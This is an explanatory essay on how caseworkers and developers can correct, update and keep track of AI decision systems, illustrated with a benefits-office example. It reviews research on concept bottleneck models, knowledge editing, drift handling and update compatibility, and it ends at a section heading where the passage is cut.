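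The office could have people label both concepts on a sample of claims that includes all four combinations. False conflicts would show up immediately in the claims with level wages and consistent documents. The office could then look for leakage among claims where income has actually fallen and the documents agree. If a lower score for "income has fallen" still predicts "investigate" within that group, the score may also reflect something else, such as savings. Or it may just be lower for claims with messy paperwork, so someone would have to read the claims to find out.

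A more direct test is to change one thing at a time, as in the bird pictures. The office could copy 100 claims and alter a single fact in each copy, for example by changing an address so that it no longer matches the other documents. Only "documents conflict" should change. If all 100 copies pass, the office can be 95% confident that the network fails on fewer than about 3% of changes of that kind. It would need a separate set of copies for each other kind of change, such as replacing a full month's earnings statement with one for two weeks at the same rate of pay.

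## Does a correction change what the person meant to change?

Suppose the caseworker has checked the dates on the delivery rider's claim and found that "pay" is wrong because the latest statement covers only two weeks. The caseworker wants this claim to go to investigation and wants the system to handle other part-month statements properly from now on. The caseworker wants everything else to stay as it is.

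The caseworker could edit a rule, change a concept value or correct the network's explanation. If the office uses a language model, someone could also try to edit a fact inside it. These methods differ in how many other claims they affect, what else they change and how much skill they require.

### Editing a rule

Suppose the office has a short program that reads the dates on each statement, and the caseworker gets permission to add a rule: "If the latest statement covers less than a full month, income has not fallen." The new rule conflicts with what the system already holds about the rider:

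1. The network reported a fall in income.
2. The latest statement covers two weeks.
3. If the network reports a fall in income, income has fallen.
4. If the latest statement covers less than a full month, income has not fallen. (New)

Together these entries imply both that the rider's income has fallen and that it hasn't. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the system has to give something up.

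Belief revision is the theory of how to change a set of beliefs to take in new information. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard version in 1985. Roughly, the revised set should include the new information, be consistent and drop no more of the old beliefs than necessary.

The system must keep entry 4, but it can restore consistency by removing any one of the other three. Removing entry 1 would contradict the network's output, and removing entry 2 would contradict the dates on the document. Removing entry 3 makes more sense, but the system would then ignore the network's findings about everyone's income.

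The theory therefore needs a ranking of how firmly the office holds each entry, called "entrenchment", which logic alone can't supply. If facts about documents rank above general rules, the office gives up entry 3. It can keep part of that entry, because entry 3 implies a weaker rule that income has fallen if the network reports a fall and the statement covers a full month. The weaker rule conflicts with nothing, and keeping it limits the change to part-month statements. The 1985 theory counts everything that follows from the entries as part of the system's beliefs, so the weaker rule is already there to keep. A real knowledge base usually stores only what people wrote, so someone would have to add the rule. Ripple-down rules get a similar result by storing the correction as an exception.

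A consistent rule can still do something the caseworker didn't intend. A two-week statement doesn't show whether income has fallen or stayed the same. Suppose the office also recovers old debts from claimants, pausing recovery if income has fallen and restarting it if income has not fallen. The rider owes 300 from last year, and recovery is on hold.

| | Before the edit | New rule concludes "has not fallen" | New rule concludes "not known" |
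|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement | Pay | Investigate | Investigate |
| Old debt | Keep recovery on hold | Restart recovery | Keep recovery on hold |

Both wordings fix the supplement, so a caseworker who checks only the supplement will find nothing wrong. But the first wording takes money from every indebted claimant with a part-month statement, including people whose income really has fallen.

The office can at least catch this beforehand, because its software can rerun stored claims under the new rule and list every conclusion that changes, including those about debts. The list covers only the kinds of claim that are stored, but no other route makes side effects this easy to find.

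### Changing a concept value

The caseworker could leave the rules unchanged and change "income has fallen" from 0.9 to 0 on the rider's claim. In a concept bottleneck model, a person can replace any of the values, and the model recalculates its answer from the edited list without using the documents again. For the rider, the probability of "pay" drops from 81% to 0.

This takes little skill, since the caseworker only has to judge one fact about one claim. But it changes only that claim, and the network will misread the next rider's statement in the same way unless the office trains it on the correction.

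The case for this method began with Koh and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Its models graded knee X-rays and identified birds more accurately when their concept values were replaced with the true ones. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) that a program made those replacements. The result therefore didn't show what people would do.

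Many later studies still simulated the user. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduced leakage, the extra information that concept values can carry, and found that accuracy on birds then rose steadily as a program corrected more groups of concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a system that describes each picture in a caption and classifies the caption. On pictures from the 20 classes it most often got wrong, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. The paper calls this "human intervention", but a program added the top-ranked concept of the correct class. That requires already knowing the correct class, in which case a caseworker could simply enter it.

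Real people correct much less. Furby and colleagues gave 12 dermatology experts ten pictures of skin conditions and a model that classified 70% of them correctly. Seven of the experts changed concept values a total of 93 times, and 14 of those changes altered the model's answer. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Of the 52 who could change concepts, 23 did. Being able to change concepts did not significantly improve accuracy. About two thirds of the blackjack changes weren't clear corrections, because the players were unsure or were exploring how the model would respond.

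Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test, with 705 people and a model that stayed the same throughout. Some participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and others told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
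|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | |
| People alone | 76% | 73% |
| With the model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| With its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| With its answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| **Concept values that people changed** | | |
| Wrong values | 22% | 33% |
| Right values | 9% | 5% |

Letting people edit the concepts added almost nothing beyond showing them, partly because about a third of those who could edit never did. On the sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. The gap may be partly because more careful participants edited more. There was no such gap on the emails.

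The lower half of the table suggests why. Edits improve a set of concept values only if they fix more values than they spoil. At the measured rates, this requires more than 29% of the values to be wrong beforehand for emails, and more than about 13% for sparrows. This calculation treats every edit as a correction, which is too harsh on people who were experimenting, but the difference between the tasks makes sense. People can reasonably disagree about whether an email applies "time pressure", while anyone can see whether a sparrow has a striped chest. Judging whether "income has fallen" should be more like judging the striped chest, provided the screen shows the dates.

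### Correcting an explanation

Suppose the screen also highlights the words and figures that most affected "income has fallen". For the rider, it highlights the delivery company's name. The caseworker marks the name as irrelevant, and the office retrains the network to stop relying on it.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). They added a penalty to the usual training error:

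loss = error on the answers + *λ* × Σ (*A* × *G*)²

The sum covers every feature of every training example. *A* is 1 if a person has marked that feature as irrelevant in that example, and 0 otherwise. *G* is a gradient that measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in the feature. The full version also has a term that keeps the weights small.

If *G* is 2 for the company's name and 3 for the amounts paid, the rider's claim adds 4*λ* to the loss. The amounts add nothing because nobody marked them. Halving the network's sensitivity to the name would cut the penalty to *λ*, so training tends to reduce that sensitivity. The correction may have little effect if *λ* is too small, and the network may get more answers wrong if it is too large.

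They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the patch's shade revealed the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network relied on the patch and did badly on the test. Adding the penalty restored most of the lost accuracy. The researchers had planted the patches, so they knew which pixels to mark.

CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting introduced in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), corrects a model through its training data, so it works with many kinds of model. The system picks an example and shows the person its prediction with an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right answer. If the prediction is right but relies on an irrelevant part of the example, the person marks that part. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training data, with the marked part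 changed and the answer kept the same.

In the benefits office, the method might take a claim where income really had fallen and replace the delivery company's name with a supermarket's, then a hospital's, keeping the label "income has fallen" each time. The network would learn that the name makes no difference. Teso and Kersting tested this on pictures of clothes with planted patches, again using simulated corrections, and the network became considerably more accurate on new pictures.

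Both methods can change how the network processes every later claim, which a single concept edit can't do. But the network may switch to a related cue that nobody marked, such as the reference number the same company puts on its bank transfers. Planted patches are also unusually easy to mark. A person can point to a grey square but may struggle to mark the misleading tone of a whole letter.

The bigger problem for the rider is that marking the name as irrelevant doesn't teach the network that the dates matter. The network could stop using the name and still treat two weeks' pay as a fall in monthly income. To teach it about dates, the office would need pairs of claims with the same rate of pay, one with a two-week statement and one with a full month's, both labelled "income has not fallen". The caseworker would then be designing training data, which takes more skill than marking a word.

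### Editing a fact inside a language model

Suppose the office uses a language model to read claims, and the model treats the rider's company as paying monthly. Someone could try to edit the model's weights so that it treats the company as paying every two weeks. Many editing methods first locate the weights that seem to store a fact, then alter them just enough to change the answer.

A successful edit should also have ripple effects, which are changes to whatever follows from the fact. The model should now use 26 payments a year for this company instead of 12, and should not treat a two-week total as a month's pay. Its output about other companies should stay the same, so the edit wouldn't help anyone whose part-month statement came from a different employer.

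The RippleEdits benchmark tests several kinds of ripple effect. *PropMEND* (2025) explains that some of the benchmark's questions follow from the relation itself, so that if an edit gives someone a new brother, other family ties change too. Others combine the edit with a second fact about the new answer. According to *ChainEdit* (2025), the first kind is the hardest. In *SUIT* (2025), three editing methods scored between 19% and 26% on those questions after single edits about well-known subjects. The benchmark's original study found that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the model's weights, according to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025).

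Even the edited fact often fails to appear in normal use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions, then let them answer freely. Six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Much of the gap came from teacher forcing, a testing method that feeds the model the correct answer as it goes along. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test supplies "Horacio" before checking whether the model produces "Coppola". A model that would have started with a different name can still get credit for the second word. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, success fell to about 10%.

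Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared such methods with a simple alternative, which stores new facts as text and looks up the relevant ones for each question. These are the results for one reasoning model after a series of edits:

| Right answers | Unedited | AlphaEdit | Stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 3% | 46% | 90% |
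| Same question, reworded | 3% | 35% | 90% |
| Related facts | 4% | 8% | 45% |

AlphaEdit was the best of the methods that change weights, and most of the others fell to nearly zero. Ren and colleagues propose, as a testable hypothesis, that repeated edits can add up in directions where the model's internal signals are extremely weak, until they disrupt the model more widely. A change of 0.01 hardly matters where the usual signal is 1, but it is ten times the signal where the usual signal is 0.001.

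The usual checks miss some of the damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a model with a gentle form of fine-tuning, and its score on a general multiple-choice exam didn't change. Anand then asked about facts that nobody had edited, each time giving the model a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. Accuracy on these questions fell from 59% before the edits to 47% after. The test was deliberately hard, but the benefits office needs the ability it measures, because its model constantly has to choose whether to rely on a letter or its own memory.

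Anand tested five combinations of model and editing method. In three of them, the exam score fell to the level of guessing, although the edits still counted as successful. One of the three used AlphaEdit, which had held up comparatively well on the models that Ren and colleagues tested.

Training on longer texts looks more promising. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) found that training a model on synthetic documents consistent with a new fact often made it behave as if it had always known the fact, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduced new facts through stories in five successive batches and found no loss of general ability.

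All of these evaluations used stored questions, and no caseworkers or other users made the corrections. The practical choice for the benefits office is to keep the fact about the company in a store outside the model, where a person can read, date and delete it, even though looking it up makes each answer slower.

The four routes compare as follows:

| Correction | Claims it affects | Main side effect | Skill it takes |
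|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a rule | All that meet its condition | Other rules that use the same concept may give new results | Wording a general rule and knowing what depends on it |
| Change a concept value | One | Usually none on other claims | Judging one fact about one claim |
| Correct an explanation | Potentially all, after retraining | The network may switch to a related cue | Knowing what should and shouldn't matter |
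| Edit a fact in a language model | Those involving the fact, though unreliably | Unrelated abilities may deteriorate as edits accumulate | Stating the fact is easy, but making and testing the edit takes a specialist |

### When people really change the model

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies in which real people used a system that changed in response to them. Its software, CoExplain, presents a small neural network as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. When a person edits the tree, CoExplain converts it into an equivalent network. It can then retrain that network, either adjusting only the thresholds in the tests or also rearranging the tests, and offer the result as a new tree.

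The 43 participants were university students. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with the AI's help. They all worked with datasets on incomes, house prices and heart disease. The researchers split each dataset in two, trained the AI on one part and gave participants a guideline based on the other, so that the participants and the AI would disagree.

| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
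|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final tree from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | None | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing also helped people understand the model. On heart disease, those who could only read the tree predicted 74% of the AI's decisions correctly while looking at it, compared with 93% and 94% in the two editing groups. This is partly because people remember rules they wrote themselves, which helps if they go on to supervise the system.

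The participants moved the model towards the guideline, as they presumably meant to, although the overall difference in accuracy on the guideline's data wasn't statistically significant. Those who edited by hand ended up with a model 19 points less accurate on its original data. That loss might be acceptable if the original data were out of date, but it would be a disaster for a caseworker who only wanted to fix part-month statements.

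The study also shows how hard it is to write good rules. In an earlier round with 14 students, many preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, and they often didn't know where to set a threshold, such as one for blood pressure. AI help roughly halved the editing time. Participants accepted about 90% of the edits it suggested, which makes it less clear whether they were correcting the AI or it was correcting them. One participant wanted a house's age to count, but the AI kept removing it, and the participant concluded, "maybe I should just follow the AI and see".

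### What correcting does to trust

Making corrections can also change what people think of a system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 online workers review 90 pictures in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. One group corrected the boxes and believed that the system would learn from this. The other group only said whether the boxes in each picture were right or wrong. The researchers had prepared all the boxes themselves, so the workers had no effect on whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed level over the three rounds.

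People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing an error makes it more memorable.

However, only the people making corrections believed that the system was learning, so the two groups differed in both what they did and what they believed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), the same researchers separated these factors using 107 participants, some of them from the original study. Neither factor had a significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy, but people who corrected the boxes formed a worse impression of how the system had changed over time. The paper's abstract reports lower trust, but its figures support this only weakly.

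Two further experiments in the 2026 paper, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants corrected the list of words the system gave as its reasons. Making these corrections had no significant effect on trust. But participants in every group, including those who gave no feedback, came to think the system was getting more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

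A false impression of progress is probably a greater danger to the benefits office than a loss of trust. A caseworker who has corrected fifty explanations may feel that the network is learning, even if the corrections never reached it. The office has to test the network on new part-month statements to find out whether it has learned.

### From simulated users to caseworkers

Tests with simulated users show whether a system responds properly to the right input. They are useful because if perfect corrections don't help, people's imperfect ones are unlikely to. But the tests leave out most of what makes correcting hard, because a simulated user always identifies the wrong value, changes it and leaves the right ones alone.

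In the sparrow study, people changed a third of the wrong values. If fixing an error required changing two wrong values, and people spotted each one independently, they would change both about 11% of the time (0.33 × 0.33), whereas a simulated user would always change both. Simulation results are therefore most likely to apply to real people when they can check a concept at a glance, and less likely when the concept is a matter of opinion. There is hardly any evidence on whether the results apply to corrected explanations and edited facts, because the people in the 2026 experiments were correcting a system that never learned from them.

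An experiment could measure the gap between what people mean to change and what their corrections actually change. It would start with a system that has a known fault, such as misreading part-month statements, and randomly assign caseworkers to edit rules, change concept values, correct explanations or override the result. The system would actually update in response. A program would make perfect corrections to identical copies of the system, using the same four methods. Every version would then process the same new claims, including some with part-month statements, some with full-month statements that show a real fall in income, and some unrelated to either.

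Suppose the original system gets 40% of the part-month claims wrong. If the program's corrections reduce this to 5% and the caseworkers' corrections reduce it to 26%, the caseworkers have achieved a 14-point drop, which is 40% of the 35-point drop in the simulation. The other two sets of claims would show how much damage each kind of correction did elsewhere.

If caseworkers achieved most of the possible gain and did little damage, this would strongly support the view that people can guide a system through shared concepts. If only the program succeeded, the office would know that the software can be corrected and that the office should work on training, time and screen design. If even perfect corrections spoiled unrelated claims, better-trained caseworkers wouldn't solve the problem, and the office would need a different system.

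## Do understanding and corrections last as the system changes?

Suppose that in March the caseworker successfully corrects how the network handles part-month statements, and tests on new claims show no damage elsewhere. By September the office has retrained the network six times and a court has changed the legal status of delivery riders. Even though nobody made a mistake in March, the fix may have disappeared by then, and the caseworker's sense of when to trust the network may be six months out of date.

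### When the relations between concepts change

Most research on drift deals with changes in the data or in a single concept. In *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021) studied a harder case, in which the concept hierarchy itself goes out of date. Their example is a phone assistant that uses location and nearby devices to work out whom its user, Ann, is with. Its hierarchy lists Dave as one of Ann's bosses. Then Ann gets promoted and Dave becomes her subordinate. The assistant can still recognise Dave, but anything it concludes from "Dave is a boss" is now wrong.

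The data alone may not show what kind of change has happened. On a work trip, Ann sleeps alone in a hotel, so "sleeping" and "alone" almost always occur together. Software that looks only at this pattern might add a relation to the hierarchy that makes sleeping a kind of being alone. Once Ann is home, the relation produces errors, and the software may need many examples to remove it, although Ann could have quickly explained the change.

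Their method, TRCKD, therefore asks her. It works in three steps:

1. **Detect a change.** For each concept, the software keeps a set of older examples and a set of recent ones, and measures how far apart they are.
2. **Ask what changed.** If the distance for any concept passes a threshold, the software shows Ann the hierarchy with the affected concepts highlighted, here "Dave", "Boss" and "Subordinate". Ann removes the arrow from "Dave" to "Boss" and draws one to "Subordinate". She can also deselect a concept that the software highlighted by mistake.
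3. **Repair the hierarchy and the examples.** The repair depends on her answer.

The distance in the first step is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If *k* scores how similar two examples are, *a* and *a′* are old examples, and *b* and *b′* are recent ones, then:

MMD² = average *k*(*a*, *a′*) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*) + average *k*(*b*, *b′*)

Suppose two old examples typically have a similarity of 0.8, and so do two recent ones. If an old and a recent example also have a similarity of 0.8, the result is 0 and nothing seems to have changed. If their similarity is only 0.6, the result is 0.8 − (2 × 0.6) + 0.8 = 0.4.

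| What Ann reports | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A concept looks different | Dave moves to another office | Stop using the older examples of "Dave" |
| A concept no longer exists | Ann sells her vacation home | Delete it and attach anything below it to the concept above |
| A relation has ended | Dave is no longer a boss | Take Dave's examples out of "Boss" |
| A relation is new | Dave is now a subordinate | Copy Dave's examples into "Subordinate" |

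The last two repairs are the reason for asking what changed. TRCKD classifies a new case by finding the stored examples most like it, so it can use the new hierarchy as soon as Dave's examples are moved. A system that detects only that something changed can do little except discard old examples and wait for new ones.

Bontempelli and colleagues tested TRCKD on artificial objects, handwritten characters and newsgroup posts. It asked the user an average of about 1.5 questions per run. When four changes occurred in sequence, it beat the fully automatic methods by up to 10 points of F1 on the artificial objects and up to 5 on the handwriting. In the tests with only one change, it gained nothing on the handwriting, because the detector worked badly there and TRCKD rarely asked a question. The classifier changed during these tests, but the user was a program that always answered correctly.

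A more sensitive detector isn't an easy solution. They tried one that flagged three or four times as many changes, but rejected it because people would probably lose interest in answering.

The simulated user also hides a more basic problem: somebody has to know the answer. Ann knows about her own promotion. In the benefits office, a court ruling that makes riders employees would move "delivery pay" from "self-employed earnings" to "wages", and a manager who keeps up with the law could report that correctly. But if a delivery company redesigns its earnings statements without announcing it, perhaps nobody in the office would know. A caseworker who guesses could add a false relation to the hierarchy, which is the error the question was supposed to prevent.

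Later work has kept this diagnosis. *Lifelong Personal Context Recognition* (2022), which builds on TRCKD, argues that a personal assistant has to ask its user, since different kinds of knowledge drift leave similar traces in the data. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for people and AI that control a system together, similarly criticizes standard drift detectors for showing that drift occurred but not where it began. The benchmark avoids this problem by recording the true state at every step. A benefits office has no such record, so it still depends on someone who knows what happened.

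### A better model can make a worse team

People who work with a system learn where it fails, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that the resulting harm can outweigh the benefit of improved accuracy.

Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Marvin was right 80% of the time. A worker who accepted a correct label earned 4 cents, and one who accepted a wrong label lost 16. Workers could instead get the right answer by a slower route that paid nothing. Accepting every label also paid nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could expect to earn money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

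Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, Marvin now failed only on some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares, and these workers earned more. For another group, the more accurate Marvin also failed on objects it used to get right. These workers earned less than they would have with no update, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The study used real people and a system that changed, but the change was scripted and happened only once.

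Bansal and colleagues measure the difference with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the benefits office's January network gets 900 of 1,000 claims right, and all 100 errors involve self-employed people. Caseworkers have learned this, so they read self-employed claims carefully, catching 80% of the errors, and sign other claims without much thought. The office then considers two updates, each of which gets 920 claims right.

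| | January's network | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on self-employed claims | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Errors on other claims | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total errors before review | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Compatibility with January's | n/a | 100% | 95.6% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 16 | 48 |

Update B gets 860 of the original 900 right, hence the score of 95.6%. Caseworkers catch 32 of its 40 errors on self-employed claims but none of the 40 on other claims. The network therefore makes fewer mistakes than in January, but the office makes more than twice as many. Both updates would also meet the office's requirement that a new network make no more mistakes than January's, because it counts only total mistakes.

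A score of 95.6% might be harmless if the new errors were in claims that caseworkers read anyway. To account for this, Bansal and colleagues also define a local version of the score, which looks only at the cases where a particular person trusts the system. The local score is more relevant but harder to measure, since each caseworker trusts the network on different claims.

Developers can train for compatibility by adding a term to the usual penalty:

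new penalty = usual penalty + *λ* × usual penalty on cases the old version got right

With *λ* = 1, a mistake on a claim that January's network got right counts twice. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates to models that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. They could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains required larger losses. Without the extra term, compatibility was sometimes very poor. One model of hospital deaths improved after training on more data, yet it got right only 40% of the cases that its predecessor had got right.

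Large language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five real updates to small open models released between 2023 and 2025. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points but also caused errors on questions the old version had answered correctly. On one set of short programming tasks, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 tasks, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

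Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities the model gives to its answers. No single sign worked best everywhere. On one multiple-choice test, ranking answers by the new model's confidence rated a broken answer as riskier than an intact one 82% to 85% of the time, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly. An office usually doesn't know which questions those are. Across all the questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. No people used the models in these tests.

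### Showing people what changed

The office can tell caseworkers about an update even when nobody can reliably predict which answers it will break, but Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, doubts that this is enough. People can't tell why the new version gives a different answer from the old one on the same input, a problem Hatherley calls "update opacity." Most explanation software doesn't help with the comparison because it describes only the current version.

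One remedy is an "update card" that lists changes in accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. Hatherley points out that cards are impractical if a system changes every other day, and that they describe the model in general, so they wouldn't explain why one rider's claim now gets a different result. Software could explain why a particular answer changed, but such explanations only approximate what the model does and give busy people more to read. Also, if two offices retrain their own copies, a caseworker who moves between them will have to use two different systems with the same name. Hatherley's paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test any of these points.

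Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested ways of showing people how a system's behaviour had changed, with 280 participants recruited online. Each participant watched a simple game character collect coloured balls and avoid lava, and corrected its moves. The software then picked, from a set of ready-made versions, one that best matched the corrections. This happened five times, so participants were working with a system that changed in response to their corrections.

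The updates often failed to help, although they followed people's own corrections. In the group that got every update automatically, only 65% of updates improved the character's average score across a range of boards. The other groups could reject an update after watching the old and new versions play side by side. When an update had made things worse overall, people correctly rejected it 42.0% of the time if they watched both versions on the board they had just corrected, and 72.7% of the time if they watched them on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

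The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking caseworkers whether they like an update notice won't show whether it works. The office would do better to show claims on which the old and new networks differ sharply than to replay the delivery rider's claim for the caseworker who corrected it. The replay would be the natural way to report back, but it would show a reassuring "investigate". The researchers could pick the most revealing board because they knew the true scores, so the office would need some claims with known answers to pick the most revealing ones.

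Outside the laboratory, people compare versions themselves. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer was using. Ratings rose and fell between releases, and dissatisfied users often compared the new version with an earlier one, complaining, for instance, that its memory or conversation had got worse. Negative reviews can't show how many users preferred the update, but they do show that people notice some changes without being told. People are much more likely to notice a change in a chatbot's tone than a slight drop in a network's accuracy at reading payslips.

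### Which corrections survive

Changing a concept value normally fixes only one claim, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* left open how a model might learn from such changes. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) proposed storing these changes.

The system stores each past mistake with the correction that fixed it. It records the mistake as an encoding, the list of numbers that the network computes from the input just before it scores the concepts. When a new case arrives, the system finds the stored mistake with the nearest encoding. If the distance is below a threshold, it applies the old correction automatically.

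Real encodings are long, but suppose the network encodes the delivery rider's claim as just two numbers, (3, 4). The caseworker's correction sets "income has fallen" to false, and the distance threshold for reusing it is 1.5. Another rider's claim is encoded as (3.6, 4.8), at a distance of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so the system reuses the correction. A claim at (6, 8) is at a distance of 5, so the system does not apply the correction to it.

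In one test, Steinmann and colleagues stored corrections for photographs of birds in a memory, then gave the system altered copies of the same photographs, such as blurred ones. Reusing the corrections raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1% overall, and from 5.0% to 88.7% on the pictures where the system reused one. Training the network further on the corrected examples raised overall accuracy more, to 74.7%, and also did better on one of two tests with handwritten digits. But a person can read the memory and delete a bad correction from it, which is hard to do once training has spread the correction across the network's weights.

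The corrections were simulated and always right. A caseworker's wrong correction would spread to similar claims as easily as a correct one, so the office would have to review the memory from time to time.

Steinmann and colleagues didn't test whether the memory still works after retraining, which changes the encodings. If the updated network encodes the second rider's claim as (6, 8) while the stored mistake is still at (3, 4), the system no longer finds a match and silently stops applying the correction. The office could prevent this by keeping the original documents and recomputing every stored encoding after each update. It would also have to choose the threshold again, because distances in the new network may be on a different scale.

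Corrections that the office puts into the weights can fade too. Neural networks trained on one thing after another tend to lose what they learned first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and research on preventing it is called continual learning. Predicting how much an update will make a model forget would help, but according to Sheng and Lu, researchers disagree even about a basic measure, how far the update shifts the probabilities a model gives to its outputs. In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues found that this measure predicted forgetting strongly and consistently, while Howard Chen and colleagues found that its predictive value was limited and inconsistent. Other methods forecast which examples a model will forget, but they need statistics from repeated training runs, so they don't carry over directly to a new version from a supplier.

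Even a small rate of loss adds up. Suppose each correction has a 97% chance of surviving a monthly retraining, and lost ones don't return. About 83% are left after six months (0.97⁶), and about 69% after a year. The network's overall accuracy might still rise over that year, since corrected claims are a tiny share of the total.

The office can detect this by turning every correction into a test. It stores the rider's claim and a few variations, each with the right answer, and runs every new network on all the stored cases before release. Ripple-down rules use cornerstone cases in a similar way. If the new network fails on 12 of 200 stored corrections, the managers can see which 12 and decide whether the update is still worth releasing. They should keep some of the variations out of training, because a network can learn to handle the rider's exact claim without learning anything about part-month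 statements.

### Notes that an agent can reread

A correction can also last if an AI agent keeps it in stored memory. The caseworker could write a note: "This company pays every two weeks, so do not compare one payment with a month's earnings." The agent receives the note whenever it handles a claim from that company. Retraining the model can't erase the note, and the office can keep it even when it replaces the model. Stored text also did much better than edits to a model's weights in Ren and colleagues' comparison.

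The note stays in the system, but its effect may change. The software has to find the note for the right claims, and a change to the search component could prevent this. A new model may also interpret it differently. For example, the old model might have applied the note only to the company it names, while the new one applies it to every delivery company, including those that pay monthly.

Notes also go out of date. If the company switches to monthly pay in July, a note that was correct in March becomes wrong, and the agent repeats the error on every claim. This is knowledge drift again, and it is harder to notice because the note looks authoritative. Rules like those in Handschuh and colleagues' Rule-Governed Memory can withdraw the note, but someone still has to find out that the company changed its pay dates.

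The office can test whether a note has any effect by running the same claims with and without it. If the results are identical, the agent is ignoring the note or no longer needs it. If claims from other companies change as well, the note is affecting more than its author intended. The test is quick with a written memory because a note can be removed and restored in seconds.

### When approvals become training data

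When a caseworker signs a claim without checking it, the network learns to repeat any error it made on that claim, and corrections on similar claims may not be enough to undo this.

Suppose 100 part-month claims arrive in a month, and all of them should go to investigation. The network outputs "pay" for every one. Caseworkers override 30 and approve the other 70, so the training data now contain 70 claims labelled "pay" and 30 labelled "investigate". The network can't distinguish these claims, so the best fit is a 70% probability of "pay" for each. Next month it therefore outputs "pay" for all 100 again. Caseworkers could override 30 a month for years without changing the output, because they would have to override more than half of the claims to change it.

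The records will also mislead anyone who uses them to judge a new network:

| Answers used to judge the networks | Faulty network (always "pay") | Repaired network (always "investigate") |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' decisions | 70% right | 30% right |
| An independent check of the documents | 0% right | 100% right |

If the office tests new versions against its own past decisions, it will reject the repaired network and keep the faulty one.

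This example is a calculation, not a measurement from a real office. The drop in the network's probability of "pay" from 81% to 70% might slow the loop slightly by prompting a caseworker to check more carefully. If only claims above 90% were handled automatically, these claims would still go to a person.

When the system pays a claim automatically, no person corrects the decision, so the recorded label is always the network's own answer. If the office adds these claims to the training data, the network is trained on its own answers as if a person had confirmed them. The office should therefore leave automatically paid claims out of retraining unless someone has checked them.

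The signed claims also need sorting by how caseworkers decided them. Suppose caseworkers read the documents properly for a random 20 of the 100 claims and decide them before seeing the network's result. Training on those 20 would teach the network to investigate such claims, while training on all 100 would teach it to pay them. The smaller set works better because its labels don't depend on the network's answers. The office can separate out these claims only if it records how each decision was made as well as the decision itself.

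### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

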